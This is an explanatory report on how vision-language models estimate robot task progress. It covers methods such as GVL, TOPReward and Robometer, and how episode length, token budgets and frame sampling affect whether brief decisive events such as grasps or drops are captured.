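# How episode length and frame sampling affect vision-language estimates of robot task progress

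## How does a vision-language model estimate the progress of a robot task?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. Roboticists have begun to use VLMs to estimate how much of a task a robot has completed. They give the model camera images of the robot and the instruction the robot was following, and the model returns a number from 0 to 1, or from 0 to 100%. A model used this way is a progress estimator, which papers also call a progress reward model or a value model.

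Researchers want progress estimates because a robot that learns by trial and error needs a signal of how well it is doing. Engineers long wrote that signal by hand for each task, typically as a distance to the target plus a test for success. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* that this work grows with every task a general-purpose robot takes on. A single "success" or "failure" label at the end is easier to provide but gives little information. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* that such a label does not show whether an action moved the task forward, changed nothing or undid earlier work.

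Suppose a robot arm has to put a mug in a cupboard. It opens the cupboard door, grasps the mug, lifts it, sets it on the shelf and closes the door. Each of these five steps is a subtask, and one recorded attempt at the whole task, from the first camera frame to the last, is an episode. A good estimator would return a value near 0 at the start, an intermediate value while the arm holds the mug in front of the open cupboard, and 1 once the mug is inside and the door is closed. If the gripper dropped the mug halfway through, the estimate should fall.

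### Progress and the t/T label

Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, define progress as a function of an observation and a goal:

$$V : O \times G \to [0,1]$$

Here O is the set of possible observations and G the set of goals. The starting scene has value 0, and any scene that satisfies the goal has value 1. That settles the two ends and leaves the middle open. For the middle, Ma and colleagues use the clock. If an expert completes the task in an episode of T frames, frame t gets the label

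$$V(o_t; g) = \frac{t}{T}$$

In a 600-frame video of the mug task, frame 150 gets a progress label of 0.25 and frame 300 gets 0.5. Much of the appeal of these labels is that nobody has to watch the video to produce them. According to the survey by Zhang and colleagues, time order in successful demonstrations is the most common source of fully automatic labels. *Event2Reward* (October 2026) still uses normalised time from expert episodes to set its progress scale.

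The label is right only if the robot advances at a steady pace. Suppose one operator opens the cupboard in 3 seconds and another needs 12 because the handle slips, and both then take 17 seconds for the rest. The same scene, with the door open and the mug still on the counter, gets 0.15 in the first episode and 0.41 in the second. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) describe the same problem in *SARM* for T-shirt folding, where a fully flattened shirt can receive any label from 0.2 to 0.8 depending on how long the flattening took. It is safer to assume only that later frames show more progress, which is usually true in a clean success even when the t/T values are inaccurate.

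Their remedy is to have people mark where each subtask begins and ends. From these marks they compute the average share of episode time, ᾱₖ, that subtask k takes across the whole dataset, and they label a frame inside subtask k as

$$y_t = P_{k-1} + \bar{\alpha}_k \, \tau_t$$

where P₍ₖ₋₁₎ is the sum of the shares of all earlier subtasks and τₜ is the fraction of the current subtask's time that has passed. If opening the door takes a quarter of the episode on average, both operators' "door open" frames now get 0.25. Inside each subtask the clock still rules.

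Failed attempts are harder to label. If the mug ends up broken on the floor, t/T would still give the last frame a label of 1. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) call progress labels for failures ill-defined and costly to annotate, since progress may go up and down within one attempt.

Two measures compare an estimator's predictions with the recorded episode. Value-order correlation (VOC) is the rank correlation between predicted progress and the time order of the frames, from -1 to 1. Because VOC depends only on order, any predictions that rise with time score well, even if their values are wrong. Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average absolute difference between predicted and labeled progress, in percentage points, so inaccurate labels make it unreliable.

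### Duration, frame rate and frame count

The T in t/T is the total frame count, not a length of time. It equals the episode duration (how long the attempt lasts, in seconds) multiplied by the frame rate (how many images the camera records per second). An episode of 600 frames could therefore last 20 seconds at 30 frames per second or two minutes at 5 frames per second.

| Example episode | Duration | Frame rate | Total frames | Frame spacing if 30 frames are kept |
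|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug in cupboard, fast camera | 20 s | 30 per second | 600 | about 0.7 s |
| Mug in cupboard, slow camera | 20 s | 5 per second | 100 | about 0.7 s |
| Mug in cupboard, many retries | 2 min | 5 per second | 600 | about 4 s |
| A whole shelf of dishes | 10 min | 30 per second | 18,000 | about 21 s |

The last column matters because an estimator rarely receives every frame. Ma and colleagues reduced every video to 30 sampled frames because their datasets differ in length and frame rate. The number of frames kept is the frame budget, and the time between neighbouring sampled frames is the frame spacing. Sampling fewer frames barely changes the progress labels. For example, the halfway point is labelled 0.5 whether it is frame 300 of 600 or frame 15 of 30.

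The label t/T leaves out an episode's duration, so scores from short and long episodes look more alike than they are. One percentage point covers 0.2 seconds of the 20-second mug episode and 6 seconds of the ten-minute episode, which is long enough for a robot to drop a dish and pick it up again.

### GVL: asking for percentages in a shuffled order

The plainest way to get a progress value out of a VLM is to show it the video and ask for a percentage at each frame. Ma and colleagues tried this and found that the model tends to write steadily rising numbers for every video, good or bad. Their guess at the cause is that VLMs learn from videos in their natural order, so that the order itself becomes a cue. Generative Value Learning (GVL), their 2024 method, takes the cue away. It leaves the VLM's weights untouched and changes only the query. For the mug episode it goes like this:

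1. Reduce the video to 30 frames.
2. Place the first frame at the head of the query, with the statement that completion there is 0%. This frame is the anchor. Without it the direction of time can be ambiguous, because a mug going into a cupboard looks much like a mug coming out of one with the film reversed.
3. Shuffle the frames and tell the model that they are in random order.
4. Ask for a short description of each frame, followed by an integer percentage between 0 and 100.
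5. Put the percentages back into time order. The result is the progress curve.

As an equation, the query is

$$v_{\tilde{1}}, \ldots, v_{\tilde{T}} = \mathrm{VLM}\left(o_{\tilde{1}}, \ldots, o_{\tilde{T}};\ l_{\text{task}},\ o_1\right), \qquad (\tilde{1}, \ldots, \tilde{T}) = \mathrm{permute}(1, \ldots, T)$$

The o's are the frames, the v's are the progress values, l_task is the instruction ("put the mug in the cupboard") and o₁ is the anchor. The tildes mark shuffled positions.

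The model receives all the frames in a single query and writes its percentages one after another, so each new percentage can draw on every image and on the percentages already written. When Ma and colleagues sent the frames one by one instead, the model had no common scale for its separate answers. Average VOC on a subset of RT-1, a dataset of robot demonstrations, was -0.08, compared with 0.74 for the full method. The drawback for long episodes is that the whole sampled episode has to fit into one query.

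A user can also add solved examples, which are other episodes shuffled in the same way, with the correct percentage next to each frame. On 250 tasks for a two-armed robot, one example per query raised the median VOC from 0.12 to 0.37. Videos of people doing the same task also helped, as did examples from a different task, though to a lesser degree. Each example makes the query longer, however, and five add 150 images.

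*D&A* (November 2026) reports that naively prompted frontier models now behave much like success detectors, distinguishing finished tasks from unfinished ones but not the degrees of progress in between. Its prompt-only method, which came after GVL, addresses this in two stages. The model first writes a neutral description of what changes in the scene, then grades that description against an explicit rubric.

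### TOPReward: reading a probability

Writing a sensible percentage for 30 shuffled frames takes more than understanding the video. The model must also follow a rigid answer format and handle numbers well, and open models are often weak at both. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, therefore do without the written number. They show the model the video up to some moment t, in its natural order, followed by the claim that it shows a robot completing the task, and ask whether the claim is true. They then read off the probability that the model assigns to the word "True" as its next output. The score is the logarithm of that probability:

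$$r_t = \log p_\theta\left(\text{"True"} \mid o_1, \ldots, o_t,\ l_{\text{task}}\right)$$

where θ stands for the model's fixed weights. For the mug episode, the probability should be low while the door is still shut and should climb as the mug reaches the shelf. To draw a curve, TOPReward repeats the query on K beginnings of the video, evenly spaced in length, the last of which is the whole episode. GVL gets its curve from one query; here every point on the curve costs a separate pass through the model.

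On 150 successful episodes, the raw score averaged -1.68 with the correct instruction, a probability of about 0.19, and -5.04 with instructions from other tasks. The score therefore responds to the instruction, but even a finished task ends far below a probability of 1, so the raw score can't be read as a percentage. To get a curve from 0 to 1, Chen and colleagues rescale each episode so that its lowest score becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1.

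This rescaling requires the finished episode, so a robot can't use the rescaled curve while it is still working, though it can use the raw score. Rescaling also makes at least one frame reach 1 in every episode, even if the mug never leaves the counter, so comparing successes with failures requires the raw probabilities.

On 33 datasets from Open X-Embodiment, a large pool of academic robot recordings, TOPReward with the open model Qwen3-VL-8B reached a VOC of 0.87, compared with 0.22 for GVL with the same model. TOPReward's MAE was 16 points and GVL's was 40, though stretching TOPReward's estimates to the full range from 0 to 1 probably lowers its error, since the true labels of a successful episode also run from 0 to 1. The scores depended on the model as well as the method, and with Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro, GVL did better, with a VOC of 0.57 to TOPReward's 0.43. The TOPReward paper suggests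 that the cause may be the chat formatting that Google's interface imposes, which also hurt the method in the paper's other tests.

### Models trained to estimate progress

The other approach is to train a VLM to estimate progress. Robometer fine-tunes a 4-billion-parameter VLM on more than a million episodes from 21 kinds of robot, along with videos of people. For expert episodes, the training target is t/T. The model assigns a probability to each of ten bins between 0 and 1, and its estimate is the weighted average of the bin centres. Its inputs are short, with eight frames per video in training.

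What sets Robometer apart is that it also learns from comparisons. During training it sees two videos and predicts which of them better completes the instruction, so a failed episode becomes useful without anyone having to say how far it got. The training pairs come from three sources:

- a success next to a failure at the same task, or two attempts that got different distances;
- two videos of different tasks, only one of which fits the instruction;
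- an expert video next to a copy that runs partly backwards, as if the robot had taken the mug out of the cupboard again.

Liang and colleagues tested how well the final scores ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task, on robot scenes absent from the training data. With t/T progress labels alone, the rank agreement (Kendall's tau, where 1 is perfect) was 0.31. Adding comparisons raised it to 0.54, and adding failed episodes to the comparisons raised it to 0.64. This is good evidence that a model learns little about failure from t/T labels alone.

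*ProgressLM* (Zhang, Qian et al., 2026) instead gives the model a single image of the current scene and a demonstration of the whole task, either as key frames or as a list of written steps. The model first finds the step closest to the current image, then estimates whether the scene lies before, near or beyond that step, and finally writes a percentage. If the image and the demonstration do not match, it should report that no estimate is possible. The progress labels are based on elapsed time only within each step, much as in SARM.

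Prompting existing models to reason in these two stages helped some large models but often hurt small ones. Training worked better. It cut a 3-billion-parameter model's normalised error from 39.0 to 17.5, below the 21.3 of GPT-5 when prompted directly, using 25,000 worked examples and then reinforcement learning on 20,000 more. The trained model also refused to answer more often on images that did have an answer, in 7.0% of cases against 4.2%.

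In the mug task, the last frame shows a closed cupboard and a bare counter, but it doesn't show whether the mug is inside the cupboard. For this reason, the survey by Zhang and colleagues treats progress as a state that depends on history, which one frame may not reveal.

GVL, TOPReward and ProgressLM all estimate how far along a task is. Liang and colleagues, whose survey sorts 114 methods by what each one estimates, call these three "absolute progress" models. They class Robometer as a hybrid because it also returns a success judgment and a preference between two episodes.

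### What the estimates are used for

Progress estimates are used as rewards, success checks and filters on training data. Ma and colleagues used GVL to rank datasets by quality, discard failed episodes before training, and give more weight to the moments where progress rose. Chen and colleagues weighted demonstrations in a similar way with TOPReward, and a robot arm's score at picking up a cube rose from 7 to 10 out of 10. Liang and colleagues used Robometer as the reward and raised a robot's success rate on one task from 20% to 85% in under 45 minutes of practice. These uses differ in how much error they tolerate. Picking the best of several attempts requires only that better attempts score higher. A robot that trains on the estimate, however, will repeat whatever scores well. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, another reward model, RoboReward, often gave the maximum score for picking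 up the wrong object, which reinforced the mistake.

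## How many frames of a long episode can the model take in?

The ten-minute dish episode has 18,000 frames, and no estimator described here processes them all at once. Most get fewer than 100 frames of an episode in one query, and several get fewer than ten. Some of these limits come from the model's context window, which is the most text and image data it can process in one query. Others come from how long each query takes and how much it costs, or from the number of frames the model was given in training.

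### From frames to tokens

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. A VLM treats images in much the same way. It cuts each frame into small squares and converts every square into a list of numbers, which takes up one place in the input like a text token. If each image token covers a square of s by s pixels, a frame of height H and width W costs

$$n = \frac{H}{s} \times \frac{W}{s}$$

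tokens. With 32-pixel squares, a frame of 224 × 224 pixels takes 49 tokens, one of 448 × 448 takes 196 and one of 512 × 512 takes 256. Robot researchers do use frames this small. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, give their VLM images of 224 × 224 pixels, and VLAC, a trained progress model, resizes its images to 448 × 448. Models differ in the size of their squares, and some also merge neighbouring frames, so no single figure holds for all of them. The examples below use 250 tokens per frame.

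| Episode length | Frames at 1 per second | Tokens at 1 frame per second | Tokens at 30 frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 10 | 2,500 | 75,000 |
| 1 minute | 60 | 15,000 | 450,000 |
| 10 minutes | 600 | 150,000 | 4,500,000 |
| 30 minutes | 1,800 | 450,000 | 13,500,000 |

At one frame per second, a window of 128,000 tokens fills after 512 frames, or about eight and a half minutes, and a window of one million tokens fills after 67 minutes. In practice, slightly fewer frames fit, because the window must also hold the instruction, any solved examples and the model's answer. GVL's answer is fairly long, since the model describes every frame before giving its percentage.

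The number of tokens depends as much on the sampling rate as on the duration. All 600 frames of the 20-second mug episode use 150,000 tokens, as many as ten minutes of video at one frame per second. With smaller images of 49 tokens each, 150,000 tokens would cover 51 minutes at that rate instead of ten, but a small image may no longer show whether the gripper has closed on a thin handle.

### The cost of asking again at every step

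These figures are for reading a finished episode once, which is how people use progress estimates to filter data. Even one reading per episode can add up to a large total across a big collection. In *OpenGVL*, Budzianowski, Wiśnios and colleagues (2025) test whether open models can run GVL well enough to sort public robot recordings. In August 2025, they counted more than 2.6 million episodes, including some copies, on the sharing site Hugging Face. Reading each episode once at their setting of 15 frames would take almost 10 billion tokens in all.

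A robot that learns from the estimates needs a new value while it is still working. Suppose it asks once per second and sends the whole history each time, at one frame per second. The first query contains one frame, the second two, and the nth query n. The total number of frames processed is

$$1 + 2 + \cdots + n = \frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

which grows with the square of the episode's length. If the robot sends only the latest w frames, the total is at most w × n and grows in proportion to length. The table compares the two for w = 8.

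| Episode length | Queries | Frames processed, whole history | Frames processed, latest 8 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 10 | 55 | 52 |
| 1 minute | 60 | 1,830 | 452 |
| 10 minutes | 600 | 180,300 | 4,772 |
| 30 minutes | 1,800 | 1,620,900 | 14,372 |

For a ten-second episode, re-reading the whole history takes about as many tokens as reading only the latest eight frames. For a half-hour episode, it takes over 100 times as many, about 405 million compared with 3.6 million. However, the latest eight frames cover only the last eight seconds, and progress can depend on what happened before that.

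Computation grows faster than the number of frames. A standard VLM compares each token with all the tokens before it, so a query twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons. Software can avoid some repeated work by storing the model's internal results for frames it has already processed, but only while the earlier part of the input stays the same. GVL shuffles its frames, and Robometer picks a new set of eight as the episode grows, so few of the stored results would be reusable.

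Gumbsch and colleagues use a VLM to judge whether a robot has completed a task, and the robot learns from those judgments. In one simulated experiment they query the model at every time step, which they call computationally infeasible for real robots. In their main experiments they query it once, at the end of the episode. For a simulated task of 100 steps, this reduces the number of queries from 100 to one, but the robot gets no feedback until the episode ends.

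They also reduced the computation for each query by cutting the video to five frames and asking for a single digit without any reasoning. Together the two changes made the model about ten times faster. Because the model sees so few frames, they prompt a second VLM, which rewrites the task instruction for the first, to assume a sparsely sampled video and avoid criteria that depend on seeing every moment of motion.

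More elaborate systems take longer. *ProgressCompass* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines Robometer with general-purpose VLMs that identify the robot's current step and check whether it is finished. The system takes 114.7 seconds per episode. The 120 test episodes average about 600 frames, and the system samples every tenth frame, so it spends roughly two seconds on each sampled frame. Processing up to five episodes at once reduces the time to 39.5 seconds per episode, because a model that is idle on one episode can work on another. This helps with a backlog of recordings but doesn't shorten the wait for a single robot's next estimate, since the queries for any one episode still have to run in order.

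Robometer alone is much lighter. The 45-minute practice run by Liang and colleagues took 10,000 time steps, or nearly four per second. If Robometer scored every step from eight frames, at 250 tokens per frame, it processed 80,000 frames, or 20 million tokens. That is a lot of computation for one skill, but each query contains only 2,000 image tokens, however long the episode has been running.

### Frame budgets in practice

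The table below lists the frame budgets that researchers have used. The last column gives the limit that determined each budget, or the most likely limit where the researchers give no reason.

| Estimator | Who ran it | Frames given to the model | What sets the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GVL | Ma and colleagues | 30 per episode; five solved examples add 150 images | Comparability across datasets |
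| GVL | Budzianowski and colleagues | 15 per episode; 45 images with two solved examples | Context window |
| GVL | Gumbsch and colleagues | 5 from the attempt and 10 from a demonstration | Formatting errors, which they blame on long input |
| Success check | Gumbsch and colleagues | 5 per episode | Speed |
| TOPReward | Zhang and colleagues, in ProgressCompass | Up to 96, or 48 for a single subtask | Probably cost |
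| Robometer | Zhang and colleagues, in ProgressCompass | 8 per prefix (the episode up to the current moment) | Frame count in training |
| ProgressCompass | Zhang and colleagues | Every tenth frame, at most 128 per episode | Probably time and cost |

GVL's 30 frames per episode left most of the context window unused. At 250 tokens per frame, they take up 7,500 tokens, and five solved examples bring the total to 180 images and 45,000 tokens. GVL ran on Gemini-1.5-Pro, and the title of Google's 2024 report on the Gemini 1.5 models includes the phrase "millions of tokens of context". Ma and colleagues could have sent hundreds of frames per episode but chose 30 to keep datasets comparable.

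In OpenGVL, the context window did limit the number of frames. Budzianowski and colleagues wanted to give every model the same input, and they sampled only 15 frames per episode, citing limits on context length. Gemini-2.5-Pro therefore got no more frames than the small open models in the same test. With two solved examples, the prompt contains 45 images, which take up 11,250 tokens. At 30 frames per episode, the images would have taken up 22,500 tokens, too many for a 16,000-token window but easily within most of the windows discussed above.

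A model that can fit a longer input may still use it badly. Adding two solved examples to an OpenGVL query triples the number of images. On a door-opening dataset, this raised the VOC of Google's open model Gemma-3-27B from 0.64 to 0.82 but lowered that of the 12-billion-parameter version from 0.52 to 0.43. The examples add information as well as length, so the result doesn't establish that length caused the drop.

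Gumbsch and colleagues used GVL as a baseline for their own method and showed the model a complete demonstration alongside the robot's attempt. In early tests, the model sometimes didn't follow the required answer format when it had to give both a percentage and an explanation. They assumed the input was too long, so they cut the demonstration to 10 frames and the attempt to 5, and stopped asking for descriptions. Accuracy on recorded data went up after these changes.

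Because they made both changes together, the result doesn't show which one helped. Using fewer frames shortens the input, while dropping the descriptions shortens the answer and simplifies its format. TOPReward's developers had already blamed GVL's poor results with open models on the format and the numbers, and that explanation fits here too. A full context window is a less likely cause, because thirty frames from each video would take only 15,000 tokens at 250 per frame, and an input that overflows the window normally produces an error or gets cut off. Length may well have been part of the problem even if the input fit, since Gumbsch and colleagues chose the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL for GVL because smaller versions handled the longer input poorly.

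For TOPReward, compute becomes a problem long before the context window does, even on a recording that has already finished. Its largest query in the ProgressCompass comparison holds a modest 96 frames, or 24,000 tokens, but the design by Chen and colleagues uses a separate pass for each point on the curve. Zhang and colleagues set the number of samples to 48. If that means 48 evenly spaced points, the model must process about 2,300 frames, or some 580,000 tokens, for one curve. GVL would need 24,000 image tokens to score the same 96 frames in one query.

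Other models in the comparison have no fixed number of frames per episode. ProgressLM judges one image at a time, and Zhang and colleagues ran it on 2.5 or 7.5 frames per second of video. They gave Robo-Dopamine, a trained model that compares frames with one another, every fifth frame and averaged the curves from three runs. A longer episode requires more queries but can't exceed either model's context window. At 2.5 frames per second, ProgressLM needs 1,500 queries for a ten-minute episode.

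ProgressCompass takes every tenth frame, up to a maximum of 128. It reaches that maximum after 1,280 original frames, or 43 seconds of video at 30 frames per second. In the ten-minute dish episode, 128 evenly spread frames would be 4.7 seconds apart.

### The number of frames in training

For a model trained to estimate progress, the number of frames used in training can matter more than the size of the context window. Robometer's underlying VLM can read far more than eight frames, but Liang and colleagues gave both videos in a comparison eight frames so that the model couldn't use a difference in frame count as a shortcut for judging which attempt was better. They did not give saving computation as the reason for the limit.

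Each training clip consists of eight evenly spaced frames between random start and end points in an episode. When the model scores a new episode, it again gets eight frames, always including the first and the current one. It could easily take in more, but this training doesn't teach it to use 80 frames, so a user who sends 80 can't assume that the estimates will improve. That has to be tested, and the results may differ between models.

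Gumbsch and colleagues also matched the input to the training for their other baselines, although shorter inputs would have taken less compute. They cut the video to five frames for their own success check, but gave RoboReward the full video because it had been trained on full videos. RoboCLIP, an older method that compares an attempt with a demonstration, got 32 frames because its video model had been trained on clips of that length.

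Even with the count fixed at eight, the frames are farther apart in longer episodes. Over the 20-second mug episode, eight evenly spaced frames that include the first and the last are about 3 seconds apart. Over ten minutes they are 86 seconds apart, which is wider than the spacing of eight such frames from any shorter training clip. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that working from sampled frames limits Robometer's ability to remember specific past events in very long tasks.

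## What happens when a short, decisive event falls between two sampled frames?

A decisive event is a short occurrence that changes how much of a task is done, such as a grasp, a drop or a button press. When a ten-minute episode is sampled at 30 frames, neighbouring frames are about 21 seconds apart. In that time, a robot can drop a plate, pick it up again and carry on without any sampled frame showing the drop.

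### The chance of sampling an event

Suppose an estimator receives N evenly spaced frames from an episode of L seconds, including the first and the last. There are N − 1 gaps between them, so the frame spacing is

$$\Delta = \frac{L}{N-1}$$

Now suppose that an event lasts d seconds and begins at a random moment. If d is at least as long as the spacing, some frame must fall inside the event. If d is shorter, a frame falls inside only when the event begins in the last d seconds of a gap, because only then does the next frame arrive before the event is over. Those moments make up d/Δ of the gap, so the chance that the sample shows the event is

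$$P = \min\left(1, \frac{d}{\Delta}\right)$$

The table applies this to a one-second event. The last column gives the number of frames needed to reduce the spacing to one second.

| Episode length | Frame spacing with 30 frames | Chance that a frame shows the event | Frames needed to be certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.34 s | 100% | 11 |
| 1 minute | 2.1 s | 48% | 61 |
| 10 minutes | 20.7 s | 5% | 601 |
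| 30 minutes | 62 s | 2% | 1,801 |

In a ten-minute episode, it takes about 600 frames to be sure of catching a one-second event, 20 times as many as GVL uses. With GVL's 30 frames, the event would have to last 21 seconds to be sure of appearing in the sample. The chance of catching a one-second event would be about 1% with Robometer's eight frames and 21% with ProgressCompass's 128.

Longer episodes also usually contain more decisive events. If the robot grasps 20 dishes in ten minutes and each grasp takes one second, a 30-frame sample will show about one grasp.

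The formula assumes that events happen at random moments, but some don't. Many tasks end right after their last decisive event, and the last frame is always sampled, so the table understates how well an estimator can see the ending. But one frame may not be enough to recognise an event. In a still image, a gripper closing around a handle can look the same as one letting go of it. If telling them apart takes two frames within a one-second event, the chance of getting both in the one-minute episode is zero, compared with 48% for a single frame, because the sampled frames are 2.1 seconds apart. Guaranteeing two frames within the event in a ten-minute episode would require sampling about 1,200 frames.

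### Events with and without a lasting trace

Missing an event matters less if its result stays in view. Once the robot has set a plate on the shelf, every later frame shows the plate there, so an estimator that receives no frame of the placement can still raise its estimate at the next frame. The only error is a delay of up to 21 seconds in the ten-minute episode, and about 10 seconds on average.

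The delay is at most 1/(N − 1) of the episode, or 3.4% for 30 frames, however long the episode lasts. The maximum delay in seconds therefore grows with the episode's length.

The exact timing of an event matters when someone uses progress estimates to pick out good actions. *Graph-Reweighted Behavior Cloning with Human Interventions for Precise Robotic Manipulation* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses changes in progress to decide which one-second stretches of recorded action a robot should imitate. If the estimates showed only that progress rose somewhere in a 21-second gap, about 21 such stretches would share the credit for one placement.

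Other events leave the scene looking just as it did before. For example, a button springs back after the robot presses it, or a mug slips and is back in the gripper two seconds later. If the sampled frames miss such an event, later frames can't show that it happened. If they miss the button press, they contain no visible evidence for raising the progress estimate, then or later. If they miss the slip and recovery, the final estimate can still be right, but the progress curve rises smoothly through the mistake, and anyone who uses that curve to filter training data will keep the mistake.

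Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026) describe a related case in *TimeRewarder*. A robot hand reaches out to open a drawer, places an object, and then pulls back through the same position. The two images of the hand look identical, although four steps remain at the first and one at the second. A model that estimates progress from single images has to produce the same estimate for both, such as 2.5 steps, which is wrong each time. They propose giving the model a window of recent frames. This helps only if the window contains a frame that distinguishes the two moments, and it may not if the frames are widely spaced.

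Many traces are visible only for a while. The mug on the shelf stays in view until the robot closes the cupboard door. The chance of sampling such a trace is min(1, v/Δ), where v is how long the trace stays visible, rather than how long the event lasts, and Δ is the time between sampled frames. If the door closes six seconds after the mug arrives, 30 frames from a ten-minute episode have a 29% chance of showing the mug on the shelf.

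Even when the frames cover a setback, the progress estimate may not fall. Li and colleagues marked 100 short setbacks by hand in successful episodes, such as operator mistakes and the moments before a person had to take over. Because the episodes ended in success, the final frame gives little sign that anything went wrong. The researchers had a progress value for every frame, so no setback could fall between sampled frames. An estimator registered a setback if its progress value dropped by more than a fixed threshold from the setback's start to its end. Robometer registered 69% of the setbacks, Robo-Dopamine 59%, and SARM, run without its subtask marks, 48%. ReWiND, another trained progress model, registered none.

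Their own method registered 92%. It links similar-looking moments from different recordings into a graph and measures progress by the number of steps to the nearest recorded success. The comparison favours this method, because the graph already contained the test episodes and their outcomes. For the other models, the results mean that the percentages in the sampling table are closer to an upper limit, because an estimator will register fewer slips than the frames show.

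### How much progress happens in brief moments?

A missed second matters most if much of the task's progress happens in it. The t/T label rules this out because it assigns the same amount of progress to every second, but labels based on steps allow it.

*Recurrent Reasoning with Vision-Language Models for Estimating Long-Horizon Embodied Task Progress* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents R2VLM, a model trained on labels that give every step of a task an equal share of the progress, however long the step takes. In one simulated task, a robot has to put a red pen into a black mug and then pick up the mug. The simulator returns one image after each action. R2VLM's estimate rises by 0.20, a fifth of the whole task, between the images before and after the robot grasps the pen. When the robot picks up a keychain by mistake, the estimate doesn't rise. The team's conference slides, *R2VLM*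 (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), list the rewards for several actions in this task, all of them 0.00, 0.20 or 0.25.

The size of these jumps depends partly on how progress is labeled. In a 50-second task with five steps, a one-second grasp that counts as a step adds 20 points under R2VLM's labels and 2 points under t/T. So the example can't show how much of a task's progress really happens in short events.

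A more informative test is which labels help a robot learn. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues compared them on ALFRED, a collection of simulated household tasks. In familiar rooms, a robot completed 2.4% of the tasks when trained without progress labels, 2.1% with time-based labels, and 3.4% with step-based labels from R2VLM. This favours step-based labels, but a difference of about one percentage point is weak evidence when success rates are so low.

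TimeRewarder gives a clearer sign that brief moments matter. It is a small image model rather than a full VLM, and it learns from pairs of frames. For frames u and v of an expert video with T frames, its training target is the share of the video that lies between them:

$$d_{uv} = \frac{v-u}{T-1}$$

The value is negative if v comes before u. While a robot practises, the predicted distance from each frame to the next serves as its reward. To predict this distance, the model assigns probabilities to 20 bins between -1 and 1, from which the distance is calculated.

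Liu and colleagues tested TimeRewarder on ten simulated tasks with 100 expert videos each. Robots that also received a signal for final success learned nine of the tasks almost perfectly within 200,000 steps of practice. When the researchers replaced the bins with a directly predicted number, performance dropped sharply on putting a basketball into a basket and removing a nut from a peg, two tasks with a long setup and then a short, decisive lift. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to direct prediction smoothing over the lift, which gives success and near-success similar values. They show the drop in learning curves averaged over eight runs but don't state success rates.

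The experiment tested the form of the model's output, not the frame spacing, since the model received every pair of neighbouring frames during practice. But if blurring a short moment can make a robot fail the task, leaving that moment out of the sample is probably at least as harmful.

### Choosing frames unevenly

One way to avoid missing events is to fix the frame spacing instead of the frame budget. R2VLM takes one frame per second from ALFRED videos and two per second from Ego4D, a collection of first-person videos. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues say this "rarely loses crucial information". By the sampling formula, an event is always captured in at least one frame if it lasts at least one second in ALFRED or half a second in Ego4D. However, they don't report testing other rates, and their videos are short, averaging 48 seconds for ALFRED and 22 seconds for Ego4D.

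Li and colleagues sample a frame every half second and recommend a spacing between a third and two thirds of a second, because wider gaps "may miss short regressions". They draw a straight line between the progress values of consecutive sampled frames, so a slip and recovery that both happen between those frames don't appear in the curve. They compared three spacings by measuring how well the graph connected failed attempts to successful ones, which is weak evidence of how accurate the progress values are.

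A fixed spacing requires more frames as the episode gets longer. When the number of frames is limited, it makes sense to sample where something changes. This takes few frames if the event leaves a lasting trace. If the shelf is empty in one frame and holds a plate in the next, the robot must have placed the plate in between. The frame halfway between them shows which half contains the placement, and repeating this halves the gap each time. Five extra frames narrow 21 seconds down to about 0.65 seconds. Evenly spaced frames would need a total of more than 900 for the same precision. The search fails for a recovered slip, because the frames on either side show no sign of it.

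*Event2Reward* used a similar two-pass search to label robot recordings. OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol first looked for possible events across the whole episode, then examined more closely spaced frames around each one to find when it began and ended. People labelled the same recordings without seeing the model's answers. On 8,146 recordings, the model and the people agreed on the main type of event in 88% of cases. This figure doesn't show how many of the disagreements came from brief events that the first pass missed and how many came from differences of judgment.

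Feng, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ProcVLM*, choose frames by appearance. A large VLM first divides the whole video into subtasks. It then describes only the keyframes, which are the frames left after near-duplicates of neighbouring frames are removed. Each removed frame reuses the description of a nearby keyframe. The VLM therefore has far fewer frames to describe, and the resulting dataset covers 60 million frames.

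ProcVLM's progress labels also follow visual change. In simplified form, the label at time t is

$$p(t) = \frac{\sum_{\tau \le t} w(\tau)\, r(\tau)}{\sum_{\tau \le T} w(\tau)\, r(\tau)}$$

where r(τ) is the share of the current subtask's visual change that happens at moment τ, and w(τ) is a weight for the subtask. The weight depends on the subtask's duration but always stays between 0.75 and 1.25, so a very long subtask can't take up most of the scale. Suppose the robot hovers over the shelf for eight seconds and then lowers a plate in two. If 80% of the visual change happens in those two seconds, they receive 80% of the subtask's progress. Under t/T they would get 20%.

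Visual change is an imperfect guide to which frames matter. Pressing a button may alter only a few pixels, while an arm passing close to the camera changes most of the image. Removing near-duplicate frames could therefore discard the ones that show a small but decisive contact.

Many robots record when the gripper opens and closes, and this signal could, with almost no extra work, mark which frames to sample. Li and colleagues instead use it to check that two similar-looking moments really match. When they left it out on an assembly task, 15.8% of the links between recordings joined an open gripper to a closed one, because the images alone did not reliably distinguish the two states.

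A direct test of frame selection would run one estimator twice on the same episodes, once with evenly spaced frames and once with the same number of selected frames, and compare the errors. None of the experiments described here does this. Feng and colleagues, for example, test their model without its pretraining and without its written reasoning, but don't compare keyframes with evenly spaced frames.

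The closest comparison comes from TimeRewarder, which Liu and colleagues train on pairs of frames, choosing pairs k frames apart with probability proportional to 1/k. In a 100-frame video, immediate neighbours then make up 19% of the training pairs, compared with 1% if every distance were equally likely. With uniform sampling, robots did worse at pushing a kettle with a stick and at opening a window, which both depend on brief, precise contact. This supports training on closely spaced frames, but it doesn't show that selecting frames would improve the estimates for a long recording.

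### Labelling the events themselves

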